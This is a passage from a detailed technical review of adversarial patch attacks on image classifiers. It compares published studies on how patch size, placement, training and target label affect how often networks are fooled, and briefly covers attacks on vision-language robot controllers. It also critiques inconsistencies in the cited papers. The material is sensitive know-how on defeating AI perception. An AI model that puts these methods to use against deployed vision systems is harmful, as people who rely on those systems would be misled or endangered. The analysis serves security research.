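The 10% figure comes from patches that had to do more than LaVAN's did.

| | LaVAN, universal patch | 2017 adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel range | unrestricted or valid, tested separately | valid range only |
| Size during training | always 42×42 pixels | disc, 10% to 100% of the image's width |
| Rotation | none | up to 22.5 degrees either way |
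| Networks | one, Inception v3 | one, or five together; four for a test on a fifth |
| Position in training | random | random |
| Position in the test | bottom-right corner, or every second pixel | random |
| Target labels | 14 | toaster |
| Success rule | 90% probability, first place, or original label lost | first place |
| Result | 74% to 89% in first place at 2%, in the corner | about 90% in first place at about 10% |

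The size range is probably the most important difference. A disc with the same area as LaVAN's square is 16% as wide as the image, and only about one in fifteen of the 2017 program's training steps used a disc that small or smaller. Every LaVAN step trained the pattern at the exact size used in the test. LaVAN also kept each pixel of the pattern as one pixel of the image, whereas resizing and rotating a patch blends neighbouring pixels, which destroys the fine detail that a fixed patch can use.

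The number of networks explains less, because the 10% figure also applies to white-box patches that had to fool only the network they were trained on. The success rule, if anything, works against LaVAN. When kept within the valid pixel range, its universal patch succeeded on 28% of images under LaVAN's strictest rule and 74% under the 2017 rule, so comparing the 28% with the 2017 figure of about 90% would make LaVAN look far weaker than it was.

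Jha and colleagues ran the two attacks on the same network, using 1,000 ImageNet images. A 50×50 LaVAN patch, covering 2.8% of the image, produced its target label "baseball" on 747 of them. The 2017 attack succeeded on 376 with a toaster patch and 347 with a banana patch. Those patches succeeded about half as often as LaVAN's, even though they had nearly twice its area if their ambiguous 25% size refers to width. However, the choice of label favoured LaVAN, since baseball was one of its easiest targets. A fair comparison would have used the same label for both attacks.

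LaVAN gives up robustness to changing conditions in exchange for its small size. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a 2022 survey, describes it as more effective than the 2017 patch but not robust across transformations. Karmon and colleagues never tested their universal patches at other sizes or angles, or on other networks, and the training would not have prepared the patches for those changes. An attacker who can edit the image file and knows which network will classify it can set the patch's size and angle and train it for that network, so 2% of the image is enough. An attacker holding a sticker up to a camera can't control how large it will appear in the picture, and the 2017 patch needed its extra area partly to cope with that.

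## How does success grow with patch size in later measurements?

In most later measurements, success is low for the smallest patches, climbs steeply over a narrow range of sizes, and levels off near 100%. The range where it climbs depends on the attack. For a patch fitted to one photograph, success can nearly level off by 2% of the image, while a universal patch that has to produce one chosen label may need to cover 9% or more.

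### Training large and testing small

Fendley and colleagues measured how size affects universal patches for 100 target labels, whereas the 2017 test used only "toaster". They drew the labels at random from the ImageNet list and trained patches for each by the 2017 method, with full access to ResNet-50. They then pasted each patch into 512 photographs, drawing a new size and position each time. The patches stayed upright, so rotation could not affect the result.

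The experiment varied the range of sizes at which patches were trained. In one series, the range ran from a chosen size up to the largest, and in the other, from the smallest up to the chosen size. The test always used the full range, so many patches were tested at sizes outside their training range.

Success depended heavily on size in both series. It dropped sharply below 9% coverage, close to the 10% in the 2017 curve. The agreement is useful because it extends to 100 labels, although both experiments used the same training method. Fendley and colleagues published the curves only as plots, without an exact success rate for the 9% point where the drop begins.

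Patches trained at large sizes survived shrinking better than patches trained at small sizes survived enlargement. When a patch 120 pixels wide is shrunk to 40, each new pixel is roughly the average of a 3×3 block, so detail that changes from one pixel to the next mostly cancels out, while a pattern dozens of pixels wide remains. Fendley and colleagues think that because a large patch has so many pixels, training places little weight on any one of them and settles on broad patterns.

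A patch trained at 40 pixels has so few pixels that its effect can come to depend on single ones. Enlarging the patch turns each pixel into a 3×3 block, and a network's pattern detectors, which have a fixed size in pixels, may no longer respond to it. A simpler possibility is that patches trained at a small size are weak at every size, because training has little to build on when almost no attempts succeed. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but both are reasons to train at large sizes.

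Success varies widely among the 100 labels behind the average. In a separate test with random placement and a patch size the paper does not give, the 15 easiest labels averaged 95% success, 15 from the middle averaged 84%, and the 15 hardest averaged 35%. "Banjo" patches succeeded on 98% of photographs and "alp" patches on 6%. An attacker who can choose the target label can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller patch than the average curve suggests.

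### One patch size on many networks

*ImageNet-Patch* covers only one patch size, 50×50 pixels or 5% of the image, but tests it on 127 networks. Pintor and colleagues trained ten patches on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet at once, for targets such as "banana", "sock" and "electric guitar". They pasted each patch into 5,000 photographs, producing 50,000 test images that anyone can run through a new network without training another patch.

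| Network | Role | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Attacker's label in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | used in training | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | used in training | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| AlexNet | used in training | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Inception v3 | new | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Salman and others) | new | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

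Even on the networks used in training, a patch covering 5% of the image produced the chosen label on only 26% to 61% of images. LaVAN's universal patch reached 74% with less than half the area, but it was tested on only one network and without rotation.

The last row of the table shows a network whose developers trained it on attacked images to make it more robust. The patch almost never made this network predict the target class, but accuracy still fell by more than 15 points. Pintor and colleagues conclude that such networks resist targeted attacks but remain vulnerable to untargeted ones. Some of the drop may come from the patch covering 5% of the image, which would reduce any network's accuracy.

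Pintor and colleagues also ran random patches on all 127 networks to measure the accuracy lost from covering pixels alone. A network's accuracy with a random patch was close to a linear function of its accuracy without one, so this loss was predictable. With the trained patches, the networks scattered further from the line. The scatter is evidence that trained patches do more than cover pixels, since it depends on how each network responds to the adversarial pattern. But they published the random-patch results only as a plot and left them out of their table of individual networks, so nobody can subtract the effect of covering for each network.

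In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues ran a similar control. They covered about 20% of each image, in the bottom-right corner, with one of 256 plain colours or one of 256 ordinary flower pictures. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the error rate rose from 21.1% to 24.9% with the colours and to 30.5% with the flowers. These increases are small for patches with four times the area of the *ImageNet-Patch* squares. The effect evidently depends on what the patch covers. A patch in the corner usually spares the main object in a photograph, but traffic signs tend to fill the frame, and on those colour patches raised the error rate from 3% to 21%.

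### From 8 to 128 pixels

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report both targeted and untargeted success across a series of patch sizes in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They trained a conditional GAN, a network that generates images from specified inputs, to turn an ordinary image fragment into a patch for a given photograph and target label. The program places the patch where an attention map peaks, so both the patch and its position are fitted to the photograph.

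The map comes from Grad-CAM, a standard method for finding the regions that contribute most to a label's score:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Aₖ is a grid of responses in a late layer of the network, where each cell corresponds to a region of the photograph. The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the label's score over that grid, so grids that support the label count for more. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Kazoom and colleagues compute the map for the target label, so the patch goes where the photograph already contains the most evidence for that label.

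| Patch | Coverage | Any wrong label | Attacker's label | Share of errors that gave the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 0.13% | 19.32% | 5.45% | 28% |
| 16×16 | 0.51% | 80.21% | 67.54% | 84% |
| 32×32 | 2.04% | 97.75% | 93.79% | 96% |
| 64×64 | 8.16% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 128×128 | 32.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, a 16×16 square, which covers half a percent of the image, achieves most of the success of a patch 64 times its area. This is a best case for the attacker, because the attacked network was a ResNet and the attention map also came from a ResNet-50. When Kazoom and colleagues put 32×32 patches at random positions instead, the success rate for causing any wrong label on ResNet-50 was 5%, compared with 98% at the map's peak.

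These numbers are somewhat uncertain because Kazoom and colleagues define attack success in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of images that receive the target label, and in the appendix, it is the share that receive any wrong label. The appendix formula divides by all images, so even a useless patch would score about 25% on ResNet-50, yet the 8×8 patch scored 19%. They must have counted only images that the network classified correctly without the patch, or used some other rule. The 64×64 row also differs slightly from the main table, which gives 99.28% for the attacker's label on ResNet-50, but the difference is too small to change the curve. The first row is the least certain because the choice of rule matters most there.

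### Patches that have to look harmless

A patch that must also look natural has to be larger to succeed as often. The 2017 tie-dye patch had to cover about 35% of the image to match the success rate of a plain patch covering 10%, and later attacks show more precisely why.

In *IAP* (Invisible Adversarial Patch), Dutta and Zhang (2025) tried to make a network output a chosen label using a patch that people would not notice. They fit each patch to one photograph, with full access to the network. Their standard patch is 84×84 pixels, or 14% of a 224×224 image.

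The program first picks a position for the patch. It scores every possible window by dividing each pixel's Grad-CAM value for the photograph's true label by an estimate of how easily a person would notice a change there, then adding up the results. The estimate is high for smooth areas and low for busy texture, so the best window is one that matters to the network and can hide changes, such as foliage or fur near the main object.

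The patch starts as a copy of the pixels already there, and the program then changes it with an unusual update rule:

δ ← δ × (1 − η · g / s)

Here δ is a pixel's red, green or blue value, η the step size, g the gradient averaged over the three colours, and s the noticeability of that pixel. All three colour values are multiplied by the same factor, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue until a value reaches the limit of the valid range. In smooth areas s is large, so the factor is close to 1 and the pixel barely changes. A black pixel stays black because its values are all zero.

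These rules greatly limit what the attacker can change. An ordinary patch has three free values per pixel, or 21,168 for an 84×84 square. The hue rule cuts this to one per pixel, or 7,056, and many of those can change only slightly. The patch still has to raise the target's score above every other label's, so if each pixel can contribute less, the attacker needs more pixels.

Dutta and Zhang tested seven patch sizes on Swin Base, a transformer network, with "toaster" as the target label and 1,000 photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The similarity scores compare each patched photograph with the original, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

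| Coverage | Targeted success | Similarity inside the patch | Similarity of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.991 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.991 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.920 | 0.992 |
| 12% | 99.0% | 0.934 | 0.992 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 |

Success is already above 90% when the patch covers 4% of the image, and enlarging it to 14% mainly makes it harder to see. The altered image's overall similarity to the original hardly changes, which suggests that the attack needs about the same total disturbance at every size and that a larger patch spreads it more thinly. At 14% coverage, 28 volunteers with a machine learning background picked out the altered image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for a rival attack that limits how far each pixel may change.

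When Dutta and Zhang replaced the hue rule with Adam, a common general-purpose update method, success at 14% area rose from 99.4% to 100%, but similarity inside the patch fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The hue rule seems to reduce success only slightly here because 14% is more than enough area for either method. They did not publish the same comparison at 2%, where the difference in success would probably be larger.

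Longer training can partly make up for a smaller patch. With the patch fixed at 6% of the image, the success rate rose from 86.0% after 500 rounds to 94.2% after 1,000 and 98.6% after 3,500. Patches trained for the standard 1,000 rounds reach that last rate at 10% to 12% coverage. The required patch size therefore depends on the amount of training, but few papers that report a required size also vary the number of rounds.

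Doan and colleagues restricted their patches even more. They trained a generator on 945 flower pictures and let the attack adjust only the 128 numbers that determine which flower it draws. The patches are universal and cover 10% to 20% of the image. Four of them, placed in the bottom-right corner, each produced its target label on 94% to 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They report that without the requirement to look like a flower, their method needed only 2% of the image and beat earlier attacks by a margin of up to 44%.

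*Seeing Isn't Believing* seems to contradict this, since its 2% patches looked natural and still produced the target class 94% of the time. Kazoom and colleagues found that training for attack success alone fooled the network on about 75% of images, and that adding two penalties for unnatural appearance raised this to between 98% and 100%. An attacker training without the penalties could have chosen the same patches, so the weaker result must come from training that went badly, and they credit the penalties with stabilizing it. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure how much a natural appearance reduces attack success.

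Fendley and colleagues made the patch partly transparent. During training, they optimized an opacity between 0 and 1 for each pixel and penalized the average, then compared the result with a smaller, fully opaque patch of the same total opacity. For example, a patch covering 20% of the image at 40% opacity would be compared with an opaque one covering 8%. The larger, fainter patches did better. Area seems to matter more than opacity, although the faint patches had 1,200 rounds of training and the opaque ones 500. The share of pixels replaced is a poor measure of coverage for faint patches, because they don't completely replace any pixels.

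### The measurements side by side

The table below shows these results, the 2017 patch and LaVAN on one scale. For *ImageNet-Patch*, the untargeted figures are lower limits calculated from the drop in accuracy. For example, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 28.9%, so at least 59% of its correct answers became wrong.

| Coverage | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Patch | Placement | Network | Source |
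|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 5% | 19% | image-specific | peak of attention map | ResNet-50 | Kazoom and colleagues |
| 0.5% | 68% | 80% | image-specific | peak of attention map | ResNet-50 | Kazoom and colleagues |
| 2% | 94% | 98% | image-specific | peak of attention map | ResNet-50 | Kazoom and colleagues |
| 2% | 72% | – | image-specific | attention and texture | Swin Base | Dutta and Zhang |
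| 2% | 74% | 79% | universal | bottom-right corner | Inception v3 | Karmon and colleagues |
| 5% | 43% | at least 59% | universal | random, away from edges | ResNet-18, used in training | Pintor and colleagues |
| 5% | 11% | at least 41% | universal | random, away from edges | Inception v3, new to the patch | Pintor and colleagues |
| 8% | 97% | – | image-specific | attention and texture | Swin Base | Dutta and Zhang |
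| about 10% | about 90% | – | universal | random | the network used in training | Brown and colleagues |
| 10% to 20% | 94% to 95% | – | universal | bottom-right corner | VGG-16, Inception v3, WideResNet-50 | Doan and colleagues |
| 14% | 99% | – | image-specific | attention and texture | Swin Base | Dutta and Zhang |

Targeted success does not rise consistently with patch size across the table. A patch covering 2% of the image succeeds 94% of the time in one row, while one covering 5% succeeds 11% of the time in another. Differences shown in the other columns account for most of this. Image-specific patches do well at small sizes, universal patches need more area, and the weakest universal result is for a network that was not used to train the patch.

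Attacks with the same name can also differ between papers. In a comparison at 64×64 pixels, or 8% coverage, Kazoom and colleagues report that the 2017 attack produced its target class on 11% of images and LaVAN on 78%. At 84×84 pixels, Dutta and Zhang got at least 97.9% from the 2017 attack and at least 93.6% from LaVAN on each of four networks. Six more points of coverage can't plausibly explain the 2017 attack's rise from 11% to 98%, since it originally reached about 90% at 10% coverage. The two groups must have run it differently. Perhaps one trained a single patch for all images and the other trained a new patch for each image.

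### Why the curve is S-shaped

A simple model explains the shape of the success curve. In each photograph, the original label's raw score exceeds the target's by some margin, and a patch of a given size can overcome margins up to some limit. Success at that size is the share of photographs whose margins are within that limit. If most margins are close to a typical value, a slightly stronger patch can raise success from almost none of the photographs to almost all of them.

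As an invented example, suppose the margins are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2, and the patch can overturn 5 points at 1% coverage, 10 at 2% and 15 at 3%. Success would then be about 1%, 50% and 99%. With a standard deviation of 5, it would be about 16%, 50% and 84%. More varied photographs, labels and positions widen the spread of margins, so success rises more gradually with patch size. The results of Fendley and colleagues, where success ranged from 6% to 98% depending on the label alone, combine many steep curves into a gentler one.

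In the series by Kazoom and colleagues, targeted success rises at a rate of about 43 percentage points per 1% of coverage up to the 8×8 patch, 162 between 8×8 and 16×16, and 17 between 16×16 and 32×32. The curve is S-shaped, but the whole rise happens within the first 2% of coverage. A plot of sizes from 1% to 50%, like the one from 2017, would miss the bottom of the curve.

Several 2026 papers that vary patch size attack other kinds of networks, two of which control robots, and success rises just as steeply with patch size. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack on OpenVLA, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, had modest success up to 1% coverage, 77% at 2%, 99% at 5% and 100% beyond. *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports an even sharper change. When the patch grew from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image, the share of tasks that the robot completed fell from 65.6% to 3.9%.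 With random patches of the same sizes, the robot completed 90.8% and 89.3% of tasks, so the extra covered area explains hardly any of the fall. The drop may be so abrupt because a robot task involves many decisions in a row, and a patch that disturbs each of them slightly more can ruin the whole task.

Measurements are least reliable where success rises most steeply with patch size. *Hidden in Plain Sight* averages three training runs per size, and the runs differed most at 2% to 3% coverage and not at all once success had reached 100%. The model predicts this, since a slightly better or worse patch changes the result for many photographs when their margins are close to what it can overturn. Kazoom and colleagues report one figure per size with no spread, so their 68% at 16×16 could easily be several points higher or lower in another run.

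*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, which tests vision-language models on 331 images, found that success generally rose with patch size but not at every step. With that few images, the margin of error near 50% success is at least 5 points, so small reversals in the curve may be chance. Among classifier studies, *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reuses the patches of Pintor and colleagues, but it varies the noise added to the image.

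At the top of the curve, different attacks have similar success rates. Once a patch can overturn the largest margin in the test set, neither more area nor a better method can raise the success rate. In Dutta and Zhang's tests on ResNet-50 at 14% coverage, the 2017 attack, LaVAN and the invisible patch had success rates of 99.1%, 100% and 99.5%. These results show that all three work at that size, but comparing their strength would require patches small enough for some of them to fail.

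### Why targeted success lags behind

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier scores the target label above the other 999. When the target differs from the true label, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted curve never falls below the targeted curve on the same photographs. Errors that occur only because the patch covers part of the image widen the gap.

The gap between the rate of all errors and the rate of errors that give the attacker's label closes as the patch grows, because a patch large enough to control the result causes few accidental errors. In the series by Kazoom and colleagues, the gap is 14 points at 8×8, 13 at 16×16, 4 at 32×32 and almost zero at 64×64. Although the gap is nearly the same at the first two sizes, the share of errors that gave the attacker's label rose from less than a third at 8×8 to more than four fifths at 16×16.

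At 5% coverage, a patch still causes errors much more often than it produces the target label on a network it wasn't trained on, as the Inception v3 row shows. This is because any disturbance can cause an error, but only features that networks share can produce the target. The ten *ImageNet-Patch* patches carry some of these shared features, since the attacker's label was among Inception v3's top ten predictions for 43% of images. A larger patch might have made the label rank first more often, but *ImageNet-Patch* has only one patch size.

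## Does a patch work better on the object than beside it?

Usually it does, but the gain over a random position is modest. Two studies tested this on ImageNet photographs with universal patches. In most of their comparisons, moving the patch from a random position to the object, or to the spot that mattered most to the network, raised the success rate by 1 to 8 percentage points. Although their numbers were similar, Fendley and colleagues advised attackers not to bother choosing a position, while Kimhi and colleagues concluded that a well-chosen position can make a patch substantially more effective.

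### Hiding evidence and adding evidence

A patch anywhere in the image can add evidence for another label, and a patch on the object also hides evidence for the true label. Brown and colleagues were referring to the first effect when they called their patch "extremely salient to a neural network".

The network's raw scores show what each effect predicts. Suppose the true label leads the attacker's target by G points and leads the runner-up, the closest wrong label, by g points. The patch takes h points from the true label by hiding part of the object, and gives a points to the target. If nothing else changes, success requires:

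any wrong label: h > g or a + h > G

the attacker's label: a + h > G and a > G − g

The patch must add more than G − g points (a > G − g) because the target must also outscore the runner-up, and hiding the object doesn't lower the runner-up's score. Hiding the object can therefore reduce the points the patch has to add from G to G − g, but no further.

In an invented example, the true label scores 12, the runner-up 9 and the target 0, and any patch placed on the object hides evidence worth 4 points.

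| Patch | Points added to the target | Label when beside the object | Label when on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 0 | true label | runner-up |
| Weak adversarial patch | 7 | true label | runner-up |
| Medium adversarial patch | 10 | true label | target |
| Strong adversarial patch | 14 | target | target |

Moving a grey square or a weak patch from beside the object onto it raises untargeted success but leaves targeted success at zero. A strong patch works equally well in both places. Targeted success improves on the object only for patches of medium strength. These can raise the target class's score above every other class's except the true label's, so they succeed only when covering the object lowers the true label's score.

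In real networks, the points a patch adds can also depend on its position. The main object is often near the middle of the image, so a patch may do better on the object just because the network gives more weight to the middle. A control patch would help to separate these explanations. If a grey square caused 4% errors beside the object and 11% on it, hiding part of the object could by itself account for a 7-percentage-point gain by an adversarial patch. Neither group reports such a control.

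### Patches trained and tested at salient positions

Fendley and colleagues hypothesised that a patch works best on the most salient part of the photograph, where it would hide the best cues for the true label and replace them with cues for the target. They located that part with a saliency map, which uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each location contributes to the probability of the true label. The map doesn't outline the object, and its peak can lie on a small part of the object or even on the background.

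They trained patches at the most salient position, the least salient position or random positions, and then tested every patch under all three placement rules. As in their size experiment, they attacked the same ResNet-50 they had used to train the patches, and counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the attacker's label. The table gives average success for 15 target labels from the middle of their ranking and for the 15 hardest.

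| Target labels | Trained at | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Middle 15 | random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Middle 15 | least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Hardest 15 | most salient | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | least salient | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

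In tests by Fendley and colleagues, using the same placement rule in training and testing mattered most. Among patches for the hardest labels, those trained at the least salient positions succeeded there about twice as often as those trained elsewhere. The patches trained at the least salient positions lost about half their success or more at other positions.

However, matching helped mainly at the least salient positions. At the most salient positions, patches trained at random positions did about as well as patches trained there, slightly better for the middle labels and somewhat worse for the hardest. Fendley and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the least salient positions resemble one another because they are mostly plain background near the edges, so a patch trained only there adapts to surroundings that are absent elsewhere.

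A patch trained for the background did about as well there as a patch trained for the most salient position did in that position, with 88.5% against 88.8% for the middle labels and 49.7% against 47.5% for the hardest. With the right training, a patch can apparently make up for the evidence it leaves visible by adding more of its own.

Fendley and colleagues report a slight gain from salient positions that was not statistically significant, and they conclude that random positions are nearly as good. The gain looks more solid in their table, where patches did better at the most salient position than at a random one for all three training rules and for easy, middle and hard labels. With randomly trained patches, the gain was 1 point for the 15 easiest labels, 6 for the middle ones and 8 for the hardest. The gap between the most and least salient positions was wider, at 13 points for the middle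 labels and 19 for the hardest.

The paper doesn't name the test behind "not statistically significant", and the choice matters because success rates differ so much between labels. Among the hardest labels, the standard deviation was about 15 points. If the test compares two group averages and treats that variation as noise, the standard error of the difference is 5 to 6 points, so an 8-point gain is less than two standard errors. A paired test, which compares each label with itself at the two positions, would remove most of the noise. Among the middle labels, where the standard deviation was 3 to 5 points, the 6-point gain is more than three standard errors even without pairing.

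The experiment also seems to have used fewer than the 512 photographs per patch that Fendley and colleagues describe for their basic procedure. Every success rate they list for an individual label is a whole multiple of 1/128, which strongly suggests that they tested each patch on only 128 photographs. A success rate near 84% for one label would then have a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

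The size of the gain fits the score model. An "easy" patch already succeeds on about 95% of photographs wherever it is placed, so hiding the object can't add much. Patches for hard labels more often fall just short, so they gain more from it.

### PatchMap

Kimhi and colleagues kept the patch fixed and varied only its position. Their dataset, PatchMap, records a standard ResNet-50's output with a patch at every second pixel of a 224×224 image, which gives a 112×112 grid of positions. The patches come from Pintor and colleagues, who trained them without ResNet-50. Kimhi and colleagues pasted them in unrotated at their original size of 50×50 pixels, and shrunk to 25×25 and 10×10. Shrinking removes detail as well as area.

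They report how often a patch in at least one position caused a wrong label, counting only photographs that the network classified correctly without a patch. They also give the average of the largest fall in the true label's probability at any position.

| Patch size | Coverage | "Plate": fooled at best position | "Guitar": fooled at best position | "Plate": largest fall in probability | "Guitar": largest fall in probability |
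|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 5% | 84% | 94% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25×25 | 1.25% | 79% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10×10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The choice of position can reverse the ranking of two patches. At its best position in each photograph, the 50×50 "Guitar" patch beats "Plate" by 10 points, but at random positions "Plate" fools the network on 39% of photographs and "Guitar" on 32%. Kimhi and colleagues also counted the photographs on which each patch fooled the network at more than a given share of all positions. "Guitar" did better when that share was small, and "Plate" did better when it was large.

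The two patches are not typical. In the journal version, Kimhi and colleagues explain that they first tried all ten patches on 50 random photographs and kept the two with the highest success at the best position. The other eight reached between 76% and 83%, and the average of all ten was 81%. In that trial, "Plate" reached 84% and "Guitar" 94%, exactly as in the main results. If the main table repeats the trial's figures, they come from 50 photographs, of which the network probably classified about 40 correctly. The margin of error for the 84% would then be about 11 points.

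### Placing the patch where a segmentation network sees an object

Kimhi and colleagues also tested a simple rule for putting the patch on the object. They used DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network, which estimates for each pixel the probability that it belongs to each kind of object or to the background. Their score for a pixel is

S = 1 − P

and the rule slides a window of the patch's size across the image and picks the position where the sum of S is largest. It needs no gradients from the classifier under attack and no test queries to it.

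They compared the rule with a random position and with a "fixed" position, which they describe as the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The table gives untargeted success for the 50×50 "Plate" patch. The results are from the journal version, which adds CLIP, a network that labels a picture by matching it to text descriptions.

| Network | Random | Fixed offset | On the object | Gain over random |
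|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 7 points |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 6 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 7 points |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 38% | 34% | 42% | 4 points |
| CLIP | 44% | 43% | 47% | 3 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% | 3 points |

Placing the patch on the object worked best of the three choices for every network, including with the "Guitar" and "Typewriter" patches and with patches of 25×25 pixels. The gain over random placement was smallest for the two networks at the bottom of the table. With the 25×25 "Plate" patch, however, CLIP's gain rose to 6 points, from 37% to 43%, while the adversarially trained network's stayed at 3 points, from 11% to 14%. Shrinking the patch to a quarter of its area therefore helped CLIP very little and the adversarially trained network a great deal.

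The fixed position did worse than a single random draw in nearly every comparison, even though it was the best of four. The four offsets must have been poorly placed, perhaps too far from the middle to cover much of the object. Kimhi and colleagues don't give the offsets, and a large gain over the fixed position may mostly reflect how bad that position was.

Random placement also differs from placement beside the object, because many random positions cover part of it. As a rough calculation for ResNet-50, suppose half of all random positions lie on the object and succeed 46% of the time, as the rule's choice does. The other half would then have to succeed about 32% of the time to give the 39% average for random placement. On those assumptions, a patch on the object succeeds about 14 percentage points more often than one beside it, twice the rule's gain over random placement.

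Placing the patch on the object still works far less well than using the best position in each photograph. For the 50×50 "Plate" patch on ResNet-50, the success rate is 39% at random positions, 46% on the object and 84% at the best position. Placing the patch on the object therefore adds 7 percentage points over random placement, compared with 45 for the best position.

### How far the PatchMap claims hold up

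Kimhi and colleagues say in both the preprint and the journal version that the rule raises success by 8 to 13 points over random or fixed positions. The 13 is about right for the fixed position. They give 8 for random positions, but the gains in the preprint's "Plate" table are 6 or 7 points for each of the four ordinarily trained networks, with an average of 6.5. In the journal version, slightly different numbers for EfficientNet-B1 lower its gain from 6 points to 4. That version's summary lines put the average improvement between 2.4 and 5.8 points, depending on the patch and its size, but its abstract still gives 8 to 13.

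The two versions also give different sizes for the sweep. The preprint describes ten patches on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The journal version's introduction and its table comparing datasets describe two patches on 2,000 photographs, but its methods section still has the larger numbers.

Arithmetic supports the smaller figures. Testing ten patches at three sizes and 12,544 positions on 50,000 photographs would take about 19 billion classifications, but both versions report between 110 and 150 million. Kimhi and colleagues attribute the difference to batching images and skipping positions where the patch would stick out of the frame. Batching doesn't reduce the number of classifications, and skipping those positions removes less than a quarter of them. Testing two patches at the same three sizes on 2,000 photographs would take 150.5 million classifications on the full grid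 and about 118 million inside the frame, close to both published totals. PatchMap therefore probably covers 20 times as many photographs as LaVAN's sweep, not 500 times as many.

The comparison of the three placement rules may have used a different set of images, because Kimhi and colleagues say only that it ran on the ImageNet validation split, not how many images it used. The number affects how reliable the smallest gains are. With 50,000 photographs, a 3-point gain on CLIP would be far outside chance variation, but with 2,000 it would be close to the margin of error of each measurement. They promise confidence intervals in their evaluation protocol, but the table has none.

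Two of the journal version's tables also conflict. In one, the 50×50 "Plate" patch on ResNet-50 lowers the true label's probability by an average of 0.62 at the worst position in each image. In the other, it lowers that probability by an average of 0.63 at random positions and 0.69 on the object. No position can lower it more than the worst one, so the two tables must use different photographs or different definitions.

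Kimhi and colleagues report that their smallest patch, a 10×10-pixel "Plate", fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of photographs when placed on the object, 18% when placed at random and 14% when placed at the fixed position. The patch covers 0.2% of the image, not the 2% they state. The result is hard to check because the plots they refer to use patches 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels wide.

An 18% error rate from 100 pixels at a random position is surprisingly high. Kazoom and colleagues got only 5% at random positions with 32×32 patches, which have ten times the area, although they attacked a different network, ResNet-50. Shrinking the "Plate" patch to a fifth of its width must also have destroyed much of its pattern. Some photographs may be so close to a boundary between labels that almost any change gives them a new label, as Azulay and Weiss found with one-pixel shifts. Testing a grey square of the same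 size would have shown how often this happens, but neither version reports a control patch. The best-position figures lack the same control, and there a grey square would also be tried at thousands of positions per photograph.

### Why much of the object is not especially vulnerable

Kimhi and colleagues measured how much a patch at each position lowered the true label's probability. Most of the positions with the largest drops were on the object, but much of the object was not among them. They attribute this to large objects having a few defining parts, such as a dog's head. A patch over the head hides what the network relies on to recognise the dog, while a patch over the flank covers just as much of the dog but leaves the head visible. The flank patch may therefore do no more harm than a patch beside the dog, which affects the label only as a new object in the scene.

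In the score model, h is large over a few distinctive parts and close to zero over the rest. The segmentation rule can't find those parts, because every pixel that clearly belongs to the dog scores close to 1, whether it shows an eye or fur. If the dog is larger than the patch, many positions have almost the same total, and the rule picks among them by tiny differences that have little to do with which parts matter for classification. Attacks that search for a position using the network's error, such as that of Rao and colleagues, avoid this problem.

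The correlation supports part of the explanation. Where the segmentation network's object score was above 0.2, higher scores were associated with larger drops in the true label's probability, most clearly for small patches. Below 0.2, the relationship was weaker. Kimhi and colleagues suggest that the patch then acts mainly as an added object, so its distance from the real one matters less.

In their published replies to reviewers, Kimhi and colleagues describe the vulnerable spots as heads, logos and other distinctive parts. They add that larger patches produce broad vulnerable regions and smaller ones narrow peaks, as one would expect if a large patch anywhere on the dog is likely to cover some of the head. They also concede that the rule can go wrong when a photograph shows several objects, because the patch may cover one that the classifier's label doesn't depend on. DeepLab may also treat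 a volcano or a banjo as background, because the version they used was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

A reviewer asked for a comparison with placement by Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that support a label. Kimhi and colleagues declined because Grad-CAM requires access to the attacked network's weights. Kazoom and colleagues, however, avoided this requirement by computing their maps on a separate ResNet-50 and using the positions against other networks. The extra running time would not have been prohibitive either, since Kimhi and colleagues estimate that segmentation adds about 40% and Grad-CAM 50% to 60%. The comparison would have tested their explanation directly, because a Grad-CAM map for the true label is much more likely to peak on the dog's head than on its flank.

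### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Fendley and colleagues and Kimhi and colleagues both attacked ResNet-50, but they counted different things.

| | Fendley and colleagues | Kimhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
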